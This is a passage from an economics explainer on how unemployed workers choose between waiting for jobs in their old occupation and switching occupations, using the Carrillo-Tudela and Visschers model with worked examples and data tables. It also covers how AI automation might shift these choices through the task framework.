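In all of these rates, a move from bookkeeping to sales counts the same as a move from bookkeeping to roofing. Carrillo-Tudela, Summerfield and Visschers (2025), in *Workers' Task and Employer Mobility over the Business Cycle*, measured how much the work changes when people switch occupations. They used Canada's Labour Force Survey from 1997 to 2015 and scored each detailed occupation on cognitive work, physical work that needs dexterity, and work that needs strength.

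As in the United States, unemployed Canadians were less likely to change occupation when unemployment was high. Each additional percentage point of unemployment lowered the switching rate by 0.9 percentage points across ten broad groups and by 1.6 across detailed occupations. On average, switchers' new jobs scored 0.08 standard deviations lower on cognitive work than their old ones, and each extra point of unemployment added about 0.03 to that drop. When unemployment was higher, switchers also moved further down in skilled physical work and toward jobs that rely on strength. Those who had been unemployed longer had larger drops in cognitive work.

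Losses are larger in recessions mostly because of the jobs people leave. Switchers in recessions are more likely to have lost a job with high cognitive demands, while the cognitive demands of the jobs they find hardly change.

In Canadian data, unemployed people's returns to their old occupation and moves to occupations with very different tasks both become more common in recessions, while moderate moves become rarer. This helps to explain why most studies that count changes of occupation code find fewer in recessions, but a 2022 paper by Isaac Baley, Ana Figueiredo and Robert Ulbricht, which counted only large changes in tasks, found more. Suppose that in good times 57 of every 100 unemployed people return to their old occupation, 33 make a moderate move and 10 make a large one. If the numbers in a recession are 60, 26 and 14, the share who switch falls from 43% to 40%, but the share who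 make a large move rises from 10% to 14%.

Technology can also change how similar occupations are in the skills they require. Dupuy, Raux and Signorelli (2026), in *Digitalization, Change in Skill Distance Between Occupations and Occupational Mobility*, found that as digital tools spread in the 2010s, some pairs of occupations came to require more similar skills and others less similar ones. As a result, workers moved more often between some occupations. If AI has a similar effect, switching rates from before 2014 may be a poor guide to which moves displaced workers can make now.

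## A model of when jobless workers wait and when they switch

Some of the people who return to their old occupation after a year without work may have been waiting for it to recover. Economists call this rest unemployment. A resting worker currently has no job on offer in their old occupation but doesn't look for work in another one. In Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers's model, jobless workers choose each week whether to wait or switch occupations.

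### Where the idea of waiting comes from

Boyan Jovanovic used the term "rest unemployment" in 1987, and *Search and Rest Unemployment* (Alvarez and Shimer, 2011) combined the idea with Lucas and Prescott's island model, treating industries as the islands. When an industry does badly, its wage falls until some of its workers would rather rest than work for less. If conditions keep getting worse, workers leave and spend time looking for a better industry.

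In an earlier version of the paper, Alvarez and Shimer (2008) estimated how common each kind of unemployment is. Average weekly earnings in narrowly defined US industries behave almost like a random walk, so it takes a long time for one of the best industries to become one of the worst. Newcomers choose the best industries and people leave only the worst, so few workers are between industries at any time. Alvarez and Shimer estimated that these workers make up less than 0.5% of the labor force and concluded that many more people may be resting. The estimate requires switching industries to be quite costly, which they saw as a weakness.

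The model has no recessions. All workers in an industry are interchangeable, so the model does not determine which of them work and which rest, or how long any one person is out of a job.

### What a worker produces

Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers gave each worker different prospects and added a business cycle. In their model each firm has one job, and the person who fills it produces, each week,

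y = A × p × x × z

Aggregate productivity, A, is the same for everyone, and its rises and falls create the business cycle. Occupation-wide productivity, p, is the same for everyone in an occupation. Skill, x, grows with experience in the occupation. The career match, z, is how productive a particular person currently is in that occupation, apart from skill. If A and p are both 1, a worker with a skill of 1.17 and a career match of 0.9 produces 1.05 a week. A 5% fall in A lowers that to 1.00.

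The career match rises and falls at random. A salesman's might fall when the product he knows best goes out of fashion, and rise again when his old customers come back. The match depends on the person and the occupation, not the employer, so workers keep it when they lose a job, and it goes on changing while they are unemployed. Each person's match changes independently of everyone else's, so one clerk may leave clerical work while a salesperson enters it. This is how the model produces excess mobility.

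Skill has three levels: 1, 1.17 and 1.46. Workers move up a level after five years on average, and they can drop a level while unemployed.

Differences in p produce net mobility. The model has four groups of occupations: non-routine cognitive (such as professional work), routine cognitive (such as clerical work), non-routine manual (such as food service) and routine manual (such as factory production). All occupations in a group share one p, which changes only when A does. p is most sensitive to A in routine manual occupations and least sensitive in non-routine manual ones.

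### How employers decide whom to hire

Within an occupation, workers with the same skill and career match form a small labor market of their own, which economists call a submarket. Firms can post a vacancy in any submarket at a cost of k per week. They keep doing so until the cost equals the expected gain:

k = q(θ) × J

J is the value to the firm of filling the job. θ is market tightness in that submarket, and q(θ) is the chance of filling the vacancy in a given week, which falls as more firms compete for the same workers. When J falls, fewer firms post vacancies, until each remaining vacancy is easy enough to fill to be worth its cost.

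In the estimated model, the job-finding rate in a submarket is proportional to θ^0.24. If J halves, vacancies per jobless worker fall by 60%, and the chance of finding a job falls by about 20%. If J is zero or negative, firms post no vacancies in that submarket, and its jobless workers cannot find a job there that week.

Workers and firms bargain over how to divide the gain from a job. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers set the workers' share at the level that makes the number of vacancies efficient, and prove that a planner facing the same obstacles to hiring and moving would then make the same choices as the workers and firms. Waiting is therefore never a mistake in the model. The result also relies on workers being indifferent to risk, which someone running out of savings is unlikely to be.

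### The cost of trying another occupation

Each attempt to move to another occupation costs c. The worker can divide the effort among several occupations or concentrate on the most promising ones, but concentrating makes the attempt more likely to fail. If the attempt succeeds, the worker draws a new career match at random, which may be better or worse than the old one, and spends at least one week unemployed in the new occupation. A worker who draws a poor match can pay c and try again.

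The worker also loses the skill built up in the old occupation and starts at the lowest level. For someone at the top level, this alone lowers productivity by 31% (1 − 1/1.46).

### The jobless worker's choice

Let Wᵤ be the value of being jobless, counting all future income, and Wₑ the value of having a job. Both depend on the worker's skill, career match and occupation, and on the state of the economy. Then

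Wᵤ = b + β × E[ max{ R, λWₑ + (1 − λ)Wᵤ } ]

Here b is what a jobless person gets this week, which can include benefits and the value of free time. β is slightly below 1 because people value income next week a little less than income now. E is the average over everything that could happen by next week, and the values inside the brackets are next week's. λ is the chance of finding a job in the old occupation, and R is the value of trying another occupation.

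A jobless person gets b this week. Next week they either stay in their occupation, where they find a job with probability λ and otherwise remain jobless, or try a different occupation, whichever is better.

If all occupations are equally productive and every attempt succeeds, the value of trying another one is

R = −c + the average of Wᵤ over all possible new career matches, at the lowest skill level

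R does not depend on the worker's current career match, because anyone who switches leaves it behind.

### Two cutoffs and three kinds of unemployment

A job ends when its combined value to the worker and the firm, Wₑ + J, falls below the value of the worker's best alternative, Wᵤ. A better career match raises both values, but it raises the job's value more because a worker can use the match right away only in a job. The two values are therefore equal at a single career match, which is the separation cutoff.

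A jobless worker tries another occupation when R is greater than the value of staying. The value of staying rises with the career match and R does not, so again they are equal at only one level of the match, the reallocation cutoff.

Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers show that either cutoff can be the higher one. If the reallocation cutoff is higher, no one waits. Anyone who loses a job because of a poor career match leaves the occupation at once. If the separation cutoff is higher, there is a range between the two, the area of inaction, in which no firm will hire the worker but the worker still prefers to stay. Jobless workers are then in one of three situations:

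| Career match | Vacancies in the old occupation | What the worker does | Kind of unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the separation cutoff | Yes | Looks for a job there | Search |
| Between the cutoffs | None | Waits | Rest |
| Below the reallocation cutoff | None | Tries another occupation | Reallocation |

A person can go through all three in one spell of unemployment. Someone might lose a job when their career match falls just below the separation cutoff, wait while the match gets worse, then switch occupations and search for work in the new one.

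In the model, someone who has just lost a job because their career match worsened is close to the separation cutoff, so a small improvement is enough to get them hired again in the same occupation. For most people still jobless months later, the match has worsened further, and they are closer to leaving the occupation. The chance of finding a job therefore falls as a spell of unemployment goes on, and the chance of switching occupations rises.

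### Why more people wait in a recession

A recession moves both cutoffs. Suppose workers keep everything they produce, the average worker produces 100 a month, and a jobless person gets 80. A worker with a poor career match who produces 83 stays employed. If A falls by 5%, that worker produces about 79 and the job ends, so the separation cutoff has risen.

The reallocation cutoff falls because a recession makes switching less worthwhile. Suppose a jobless bookkeeper can switch to another occupation and start work at once, at a cost of 350. If she waits instead, she has a 4% chance each month of getting back into bookkeeping and a 1% chance of retiring, so her wait would last 20 months on average. Each of those months is worth 20 more to her if she is working than if she is jobless. Switching therefore gains her 400, which is more than it costs, so she switches.

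When A falls by 5%, a month of work produces 95 and is worth only 15 more than being jobless. The gain from switching drops to 300 and she waits. (The example treats the fall as lasting. The effect would be smaller in a short recession.)

The same logic holds in the full model. At the reallocation cutoff, the average gain from a new career match exactly covers the cost:

c = the average of [ Wᵤ with a new match − Wᵤ at the cutoff ]

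A fall in A hurts people with good career matches more than people at the cutoff, because those with good matches would soon be earning wages that depend on A, while people at the cutoff are living on b, which does not. The average gain from switching therefore shrinks while c stays the same, so only people with even worse matches still find it worth switching. The difficulty of finding a job in a recession strengthens this effect, because people with good matches can then expect a longer search as well as lower wages.

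Waiting also makes switching respond more to the business cycle. If jobless workers near the reallocation cutoff could get jobs in their old occupation, they would give up more by leaving in good times, when those jobs are easier to find. Workers who are resting can't get those jobs, so good times don't give them this reason to stay. This helps the model produce less switching in recessions, as in the US data.

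### Why movers' spells lengthen most

Movers take longer mainly because they wait before switching and then rest or search in the new occupation. The switch itself lasts about two weeks on average.

In a recession, people in the middle of the area of inaction are further from both the separation and reallocation cutoffs. Their career match has to improve more before they become employable in their old occupation, or worsen more before they give up on it. Those who eventually switch have to wait until their match falls to the now lower reallocation cutoff. Their new match is also more likely to be below the new occupation's separation cutoff, in which case they have to wait again. People who have just lost a job and are near the separation cutoff are less affected, and many of them end up as stayers.

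Recessions in the model therefore reduce the chances of leaving unemployment more for the long-term unemployed than for the newly unemployed, which produces a large rise in long spells. Even when A is 5% below its average, a resting worker still has about a 25% chance of leaving that state within a month, in one direction or the other.

### What makes workers more willing to wait

In a simplified version of the model without recessions, Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers prove that the distance between the cutoffs grows when switching costs more, when b is higher and when the worker has more experience, and shrinks when changes in career match last longer.

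For example, if switching cost the bookkeeper 450 instead of 350, she would wait even in normal times. She would also wait if she got 85 a month while jobless, because a month of work would then be worth only 15 more than a month without it. But if bad career matches lasted longer and her monthly chance of getting back into bookkeeping were 3%, waiting would take 25 months on average. She would then switch even in the recession, because waiting would cost 25 × 15 = 375, more than the 350 cost of switching.

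The proof has to account for opposing effects. A higher switching cost also makes employed workers keener to keep their jobs, which lowers the separation cutoff, but it lowers the reallocation cutoff by more. More experience likewise lowers both cutoffs, and the reallocation cutoff by more. In the estimated model, experienced workers lose their jobs less often but wait longer when they do.

### Estimating the model

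Nobody can observe a career match directly, so Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers chose the model's parameters to make its simulated workers resemble the people in the SIPP, the US household survey behind their data on switching. They turned the simulations into artificial survey panels with the same coding errors as the SIPP, and measured both the same way.

The overall share of workers who switch careers mostly determines the model's cost of switching, and the slow rise in that share over a spell of unemployment helps determine how long changes in a worker's career match last. The extra earnings that come with experience help determine skill levels, and the change in switching during recessions helps determine how fast skills fade.

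| What the model estimates | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Total cost of moving to a new occupation | About 15 weeks of output |
| What a jobless person gets (b) | About 80% of average output |
| Productivity an experienced worker loses in a jobless year | About 5% |
| Cost to a firm of filling a job | About 30% of a week's output |
| Best career match relative to the worst | 2.20 |
| Most productive occupation group relative to the least | 1.09 to 1.13, depending on A |

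The 15 weeks come from an average of two attempts, at about 7.6 weeks each. By comparison, a jobless person of average productivity who waits gives up about a fifth of a week's output each week, or only about 10 weeks of output over a full year, before counting the loss of skill.

Career matches vary far more than occupations do. The estimates imply that a worker's match typically changes by about 5% over a year, compared with about 1.4% for aggregate productivity. To check whether this much variation in matches is plausible, Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers compared the pay differences it implies among similar workers with estimates from US household data. In the model, the average wage is 1.41 times the lowest, slightly below the range of 1.46 to 1.90 in the data.

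The estimated separation cutoff is above the reallocation cutoff in all four groups, so some jobless workers in the model wait rather than switch occupations. This conclusion depends heavily on how many people return to their old occupation after long unemployment, because the model assumes they waited until their prospects there improved.

The model also predicts that workers rehired in their old occupation (stayers) lose their jobs more often than those who switch (movers), because stayers are still near the separation cutoff. In the model, the separation rate for new hires is 3.7% for stayers and 2.7% for movers. The gap is much smaller in the data, where the rates are 2.6% and 2.4%.

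Resting workers also distort the usual measures of hiring. Across the whole simulated economy, when market tightness doubles, the job-finding rate rises by about 41%. Within a single submarket, the same doubling raises the rate by only 18%. The difference arises mostly because the unemployed include resting workers, whom no firm is trying to hire. When the economy improves, many of them become employable again, so hiring rises by more than the extra vacancies would explain.

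### How well the model matches recessions

The estimation did not use the size of the swings in unemployment, so comparing them with the data tests the model. The volatility of unemployment, meaning its typical percentage distance from trend, is 0.14 in the model and 0.15 in the data. If the trend rate were 5%, unemployment would typically be about 0.7 percentage points above or below it. These figures cover only people who leave a job, become unemployed and find another job. This group averages 3.5% of the labor force in the data, compared with an official unemployment rate of 6.3%, but it accounts for about three-quarters of the changes in the official rate.

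The mix of spell lengths was not a target either. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers (2023) report in their *Supplement to "Unemployment and Endogenous Reallocation over the Business Cycle"* that 43% of the unemployed have been jobless for up to two months in both the model and the data. The share jobless for 13 to 18 months is 6% in the model and 5% in the data. When unemployment is 10% above its trend, the share jobless for more than 13 months rises by about 19% in the model and 14% in the data.

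Vacancies also fall when unemployment rises, which Abraham and Katz took as a sign of weak demand rather than shifts between sectors. The correlation between vacancies and unemployment is −0.66 in the model and −0.95 in the data.

Rest unemployment becomes more common than search unemployment only in deep recessions. In mild recessions and expansions, most jobless workers are searching in their own occupation. In expansions, rest unemployment almost disappears among young workers but remains common among prime-aged workers, who have more skill to lose by switching.

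The model also misses some features of the data:

- Vacancies vary too little, with a volatility of 0.04 against 0.11 in the data. Part of the gap comes from smoothing the simulated series, and without smoothing the model's figure is 0.07.
- Stayers' spells respond too little to recessions. When unemployment is 10% above its trend, their average spell lengthens by about 0.12 months in the model and 0.24 in the data. For movers the figures are 0.27 and 0.30. The gap between movers and stayers therefore widens about twice as much in the model as it does in reality.
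- Too many people move up from routine cognitive work. In the model, 17.5% of the jobless from this group find jobs in non-routine cognitive work, against 7.8% in the data. This was one of the facts the estimation tried to match. It matters for AI, since clerks and salespeople have fewer good alternatives than the model gives them.

### Removing parts of the model

Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers tested which parts of the model matter by removing some and re-estimating it. They first made all occupations equally productive at all times (p = 1), leaving only career matches, skills and the business cycle, and the results barely changed.

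They then made switching impossible in two versions of the model. One still had to match how long people stay unemployed, and the other relaxed that requirement to get larger swings in unemployment.

| | Data | Full model | Occupations equally productive | No switching, spells matched | No switching, spells relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volatility of unemployment | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
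| Volatility of vacancies | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Volatility of the job-finding rate | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Volatility of the separation rate | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Share jobless for 13 to 18 months | 5% | 6% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| Rise in share jobless for over 13 months when unemployment is 10% above trend | 14% | 19% | 18% | 7% | 5% |

Both versions without switching produce too much long-term unemployment in ordinary times and too small a rise in it during recessions. Without a reallocation cutoff, people with poor career matches can only wait for those matches to improve. The first version gets enough of them back to work only if career matches change by much larger amounts. These changes outweigh the effect of A, so a recession hardly alters who has a job. The second version has smaller changes in career match and larger swings in unemployment,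 but almost no difference in job finding between young and older workers.

The possibility of switching affects unemployment a lot, even though people spend little time on the switch. It gives the long-term unemployed a second way out of unemployment, which becomes harder to reach in a recession.

The version with equally productive occupations is the main evidence against Lilien's view that differences between sectors drive unemployment. It shows that the differences between occupation groups from 1983 to 2014, at most 13% in the model, were too small to matter much for the swings in unemployment. A much larger difference could still have an effect. The model also could not detect a shock to a single occupation, because it has only four groups and p changes only when A does.

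Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers tried two other variations, both with equally productive occupations. When skills do not fade during unemployment, the volatility of unemployment rises to 0.20, which is too high. Fading skills give workers a reason to leave before they lose more, so waiting changes less over the cycle.

They also re-estimated the model for men who were out of the labor force for part of their time without a job. The volatility of joblessness is 0.09 in this version and 0.11 in the data. Rest accounts for about 40% of joblessness even when the economy is at its strongest, so some people who say they are not looking for work may be waiting in the same way as the unemployed.

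### What causes a recession in the model

Every recession in the model starts with a fall in aggregate productivity, A. If A stayed constant, p would too, and changes in individual career matches would cancel out across a large number of workers. Some people would always be searching, resting or switching, but the unemployment rate would settle at a steady level. Waiting and switching spread the effects of a fall in A and make them larger.

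The amplification is large, since output per worker typically varies by about 1% around its trend and unemployment by 14%. One reason is the small gap between what people produce and what they get while jobless. If output is 100 and b is 83, the gap is 17, so a 1% fall in output reduces it by about 6%. The area of inaction adds to the amplification because a fall in A pushes many workers below the separation cutoff while discouraging those already waiting from leaving. Both effects depend on the estimate of b, which no survey measures directly.

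Because productivity is the only source of recessions in the model, unemployment follows it too closely. The correlation between unemployment and output per worker is −0.94 in the model and −0.50 in the data. Much of the actual movement in unemployment must have had other causes, such as changes in spending. The model matches the overall size of the movement in unemployment, but with productivity causing all of it.

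## What AI automation would change in the model

In Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers's model, recessions happen because every worker produces less for a while. AI automation could reduce the need for workers even while total output grows. The task framework, from another branch of economics, describes how that happens and helps show which parts of the waiting-and-switching model AI would alter.

### The task framework

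The task framework treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A bookkeeper, for example, enters invoices, reconciles accounts, chases late payers and explains the figures to the business owner. For each task, employers use a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) sets out the current form of the framework, with several types of workers and several kinds of technology.

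Automation displaces people from some tasks, which lowers demand for their labor. It also makes production cheaper, so output grows and employers need more people for the remaining tasks. Technology can also create new tasks for people, such as checking the software's output. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect. They attribute the slow growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

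In the simplest version of the framework, no other group of workers can do the same tasks, and the wage of a group such as bookkeepers is

w = (Y/N)^(1/ε) × m^(1 − 1/ε) × S^(1/ε)

Y is the economy's total output, N is the number of bookkeepers, m is how productive they are at their tasks, and S is their share of all tasks in the economy. ε is between 0 and 1 and measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

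Suppose ε is 0.5, software takes over 10% of the bookkeepers' tasks, and total output grows by 3%. Their wage is multiplied by (1.03 × 0.9)², or about 0.86, so it falls by 14%. If new tasks replaced half of the lost ones, it would fall by 4%. Without new tasks, total output would have to grow by 11% to keep the wage unchanged.

Even a tool that only helps people with their existing tasks can lower their pay. In the same example, a tool that makes bookkeepers 10% more productive cuts their wage by 9% unless total output grows, because cheaper bookkeeping doesn't lead businesses to need 10% more of it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that technology that "augments" workers raises their wages. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* develops two models of AI as such a tool, on the grounds that people currently use AI more often to help with work than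 to replace workers.

Displacement also spreads across occupations. Bookkeepers who lose tasks to automation compete for payroll clerks' tasks, which lowers payroll clerks' pay. Those clerks then compete for other workers' tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects.

They also measured the past effects of automation, using 500 groups of US workers defined by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country. Between 1980 and 2016, when a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Automation and new tasks together account for 67% to 84% of the changes in relative wages between groups. These estimates compare groups with each other, so they leave out any gain from automation that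 all workers shared.

In its basic form, the task framework has no unemployment because wages adjust until everyone has a job. It can suggest how strongly AI would affect an occupation, but working out what people do after losing their jobs requires a model in which they can wait for work or switch occupations.

### AI in each part of the model

The table lists the main ways AI could alter Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers's model and how each would move the two cutoffs. A higher separation cutoff ends more jobs, and a higher reallocation cutoff leads more unemployed workers to switch occupations.

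| Part of the model | How AI might change it | Separation cutoff | Reallocation cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate productivity (A) | Everyone produces more | Falls | Rises |
| Occupation-wide productivity (p), one occupation | Work there loses value | Rises | Rises |
| Occupation-wide productivity (p), all occupations | Work loses value everywhere | Rises | Falls |
| Career match (z) | Bad matches last longer | Moves closer to the other | Moves closer to the other |
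| Skill (x) | Experience is worth less | Rises | Rises by more |
| Switching cost (c) | Good alternatives are harder to reach | Falls | Falls by more |
| Entry of young workers | Fewer start in exposed occupations | No change | No change |

**Aggregate productivity.** If AI raised everyone's output, the effects in the model would be the reverse of a recession's, with fewer people losing jobs and more of the jobless switching sectors. These effects would probably not last. The model keeps what a jobless person gets (b) fixed, at about 80% of average output, which is reasonable over a business cycle. Over decades, though, benefits and the value of free time tend to rise with output. If they didn't, ordinary economic growth would by now have made unemployment very rare.

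**Occupation-wide productivity** is the closest match to automation. It represents the value of what workers in an occupation produce, so it falls if software lowers the price of their work, even if each worker produces more. When it falls in one occupation, some workers there lose their jobs and other occupations become more attractive, so fewer of the unemployed wait for work there.

This already happens on a small scale in the estimated model. In routine manual occupations such as factory production, where p falls most in a recession, the separation cutoff rises steeply but the reallocation cutoff barely moves. The attraction of other occupations offsets workers' usual reluctance to switch in a recession. In non-routine manual occupations such as food service, which recessions hurt least, the reallocation cutoff falls a lot.

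If AI lowered p in every occupation, the effect would be the same as a fall in A, and more people would wait. This would be true even if the fall lasted, because the model's recessions are already persistent. The estimates of Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers imply that, without further shocks, half of a fall in A would remain after about nine years. Lasting damage makes people leave an occupation only if it is worse there than elsewhere.

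**Career match.** AI would affect workers in the same occupation differently. One bookkeeper might learn to supervise the software, while another's clients have all bought it. Workers in the model have a reason to wait because a poor match can improve at random. If the second bookkeeper's clients will never return, her match has no chance of improving, and she has less reason to wait.

**Skill.** If AI let newcomers do much of what experienced people do, experience would be worth less. Suppose the productivity advantage of the most skilled workers over newcomers shrank from 46% to 17%. Starting again in another occupation would then lower their productivity by 15% instead of 31%. More experienced workers would switch, but only because AI had already made their experience less valuable. If AI instead made experience more valuable, for example because only experts can spot its mistakes, experienced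 people who lost their jobs would wait longer before switching.

**Switching cost.** AI could make switching cheaper by helping people learn a new job. But it could also make it more expensive by damaging the occupations that people usually move to. The model has estimates of where workers can get a new career match if they search in a way that guarantees one:

| Old occupation group | Non-routine cognitive | Routine cognitive | Non-routine manual | Routine manual |
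|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine cognitive (professional work) | 44% | 56% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Routine cognitive (clerical work, sales) | 41% | 38% | 21% | 0% |
| Non-routine manual (food service) | 0% | 9% | 38% | 52% |
| Routine manual (factory production) | 0% | 14% | 77% | 9% |

Language models mostly affect cognitive work, and 79% of a clerical worker's new matches come from the two cognitive groups. Clerical workers can avoid these groups by searching only in manual work, but most of their attempts will then fail. In the model, the chance of getting a new match from a group is

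share^0.96 × effort^0.04

where the share comes from the table and effort is the fraction of the search devoted to that group. A clerical worker who puts all their effort into non-routine manual work has a chance of 0.21^0.96, or about 22%, per attempt. Each attempt costs about 7.6 weeks of output, so getting one new match costs 34 weeks of output on average. For professional workers the chance is about one in 200, so they have almost no way out of cognitive work.

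These shares reflect where workers moved between 1983 and 2014, and they may find new routes if enough need to. But if AI damaged both cognitive groups, the cost of switching would at first be several times higher, and more displaced workers would wait rather than switch.

The value of a filled job determines how many vacancies firms post. That value includes all future profits from the job, so it falls as soon as employers expect AI to take over the work. Suppose a job earns the firm the same profit each month and would normally last four years, but the employer now expects software to replace the worker after one. The job's value falls by three-quarters. In the estimated model, this would cut vacancies per jobless worker by 84% and the job-finding rate by about 35%.

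People who already have such jobs would mostly keep them for now, because their employers have already paid to hire them and still make a profit on them each month. The model therefore implies that if employers see AI coming, hiring should fall before layoffs rise. Data on AI-exposed workers can test this prediction.

**Entry of young workers.** New workers replace those who retire, starting out unemployed and at the lowest skill level. The model assigns 62% of them to non-routine cognitive occupations and 15% to routine cognitive ones, regardless of how those occupations are doing, though they can switch before their first job. The model can't represent employers cutting back on junior staff and young people choosing other careers as a result.

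Occupations have often shrunk by taking in fewer young people. In the model, routine manual work fell from 25.8% of employment in 1984 to 15.7% in 2014. Newcomers and retirements account for 6.2 points of that fall, and moves by the unemployed account for the other 3.9. Moves by the unemployed account for a larger part of the fall in routine cognitive work, which includes the clerical jobs most exposed to AI. They explain 3.4 points of the 4.6-point fall in its share.

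The retirement rate limits how fast an occupation can shrink in this way. Working lives in the model last 40 years on average, so about 2.5% of workers retire each year. An occupation that took in no newcomers would lose about 22% of its workers in ten years but only 7% in three.

### Waiting or switching

Whether a displaced worker waits or switches depends on the chance that the old job comes back and on how good the alternatives are. Suppose a bookkeeper's old job paid 1 a month and she gets 0.5 a month while jobless. She values income next month at 0.995 of income now, so a wage of 1 forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200 to her.

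A worker can switch at once to a job that pays 0.9, which is worth 180. Switching costs her four months of her old wage, or 4, which is close to the 15 weeks of output in the model. The net value of switching is 176.

If she waits, she has a chance λ each month of getting her old job back. The value of waiting, W, is

W = 0.5 + 0.995 × [ λ × 200 + (1 − λ) × W ]

Setting W to 176 gives λ = 1.6%. If her monthly chance of getting the old job back is higher than that, she should wait.

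Suppose AI also lowers pay in the occupations she could move to, so the new job pays only 0.8. Switching is then worth 160 − 4 = 156, and the threshold falls to 0.6%. If her chance is 1%, she should now wait, whereas she should switch if AI hasn't affected other occupations, even though her prospects in bookkeeping are the same either way.

| | Value of switching | Monthly chance of return above which waiting pays |
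|---|---|---|
| New job pays 0.9 | 176 | 1.6% |
| New job pays 0.8 | 156 | 0.6% |
| New job pays 0.9, old job returns at 0.95 | 176 | 2.7% |
| New job pays 0.9, jobless income is 0.2 | 176 | 2.8% |
| New job pays 0.8, jobless income is 0.2 | 156 | 1.3% |

Lasting displacement lowers workers' chance of returning, which pushes them to switch. If they have no chance, waiting is worth only 100, far less than either new job. Broad displacement lowers the value of switching, which pushes them to wait. Displacement by AI could be both lasting and broad, and the outcome would depend on which effect was larger.

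The thresholds are surprisingly low. With a 1.6% monthly chance, the bookkeeper would wait more than five years on average, which few people would do. She waits because in the example she receives 0.5 a month for as long as she is jobless, and because a lower wage in the new job would be permanent. In reality benefits run out, and someone left with only 0.2 a month would need a much better chance of return to keep waiting. With a 1% chance, that person would switch in both cases.

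### Would larger gaps between occupations matter?

Differences between occupations added little to recessions in Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers's model, but those differences never exceeded 13%, and the permanent part was only about 3%.

Automation can slowly lower a group's pay by a large amount and still contribute little to any one recession. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that when a group lost 10% of its tasks, its relative wages fell by about as much as the model's biggest gap between occupations. That fall happened gradually over 36 years. Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers studied much the same period, but they were explaining why unemployment rises and falls every few years, so the two findings don't conflict.

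A large, fast shock would be different. The model's estimates imply that career matches have a standard deviation of about 12%, so if AI lowered p in an occupation by 20%, a worker with an average match would be about as productive as someone who used to be at the 4th percentile. Only about 4% of the model's workers are unemployed on average, so this shock would probably push a large part of the occupation below the separation cutoff.

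Experienced workers would be better protected. After a 20% fall in their occupation's productivity, someone at the top skill level with an average match would still produce 1.46 × 0.8 = 1.17 times as much as they would as a newcomer in an unaffected occupation. They would have little reason to switch occupations, and if they lost their job, they might well wait for another in the same occupation. Newcomers would produce 20% less than they could elsewhere, so they would have the most to gain from switching. Productivity would have to fall by more than 31% before the most experienced workers would produce more by starting again in another occupation. That is more than twice the largest gap in the model between 1983 and 2014.

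Occupations may also have mattered more in the past than these results suggest. Wiczer, who traced part of long-term unemployment to occupations, found that the length of unemployment spells differs more between occupations when spells are longer on average. The correlation between the average length and these differences is 0.86 in US data and 0.94 in the model.

Wiczer's model gives each occupation its own shocks, so it can represent the collapse of a single occupation. To study AI with Carrillo-Tudela and Visschers's model, economists would have to add a shock that hits some occupations while the rest of the economy grows.

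### What the model leaves out

Several things that would matter for AI have no counterpart in the model at all, whatever values its terms take.

**Changes within a job.** Each firm in the model has one job, which either exists or doesn't. In reality, an employer who buys software to enter invoices may keep the bookkeeper and have her spend more time advising clients. Workers can therefore adapt to automation without becoming unemployed or changing occupation. A model that treats every lost task as a fall in p would overstate job losses. It would also miss cases in which an employer combines what is left of three jobs into one.

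**Leaving the labor force.** Workers in the model retire at random rather than by choice. Older people who lose a job to AI may prefer early retirement or disability benefits to waiting or switching. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) makes leaving the labor force a choice that depends on workers' job prospects.

**Crowding.** The cutoffs depend on a worker's own match, skill and occupation and on productivity, but not on how many other people are looking for work. If thousands of former clerks moved into sales, firms in the model would post enough extra vacancies to hire them as quickly as before, and at the same pay. In the task framework, pay in an occupation falls as more people enter it. Levy Yeyati's model includes this effect and a queue for retraining. Because the waiting-and-switching model leaves out crowding, it makes a broad shock too easy to escape.

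Firms in the model can always sell what their workers produce, so waiters don't lose hours when displaced clerks cut back on restaurant meals. The model therefore leaves out one way job losses in exposed occupations could spread to occupations that AI can't do.

Workers in the model know the true chance that their prospects will improve. This may be roughly right for recessions, which people have lived through before, but nobody has seen AI automation on this scale. Suppose the bookkeeper in the example thinks her old job may come back when it never will. If she waits a year and then takes the job that pays 0.9, she loses the equivalent of 4.4 months of her old wage, slightly more than the cost of switching itself. People could also make the opposite mistake and leave an occupation that AI turns out to help.

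In the model, governments also have no reason to slow AI down or to help the people it displaces. Workers and firms already make the choices a planner would, so a policy that moved unemployed people to other sectors sooner would lower total output net of costs.

But this result follows from the model's assumptions. Workers don't mind risk, so they gain nothing from insurance against losing their occupation, and they don't slow each other down. In Levy Yeyati's model, by contrast, each displaced worker lengthens the retraining queue for the others, so firms can profit from adopting AI sooner than is good for society. Levy Yeyati also cites a 2025 paper by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, which finds that automation can be too fast when displaced workers are slow to move and can't borrow enough to get by.

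The proof that workers' and firms' choices are efficient also covers only how they respond to changes in productivity. The model takes those changes as given, and no firm in it decides whether or when to automate. The proof therefore can't show whether firms are adopting AI too quickly, even if the model's other assumptions are right.

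## Whether AI-exposed workers lose jobs faster or find them more slowly

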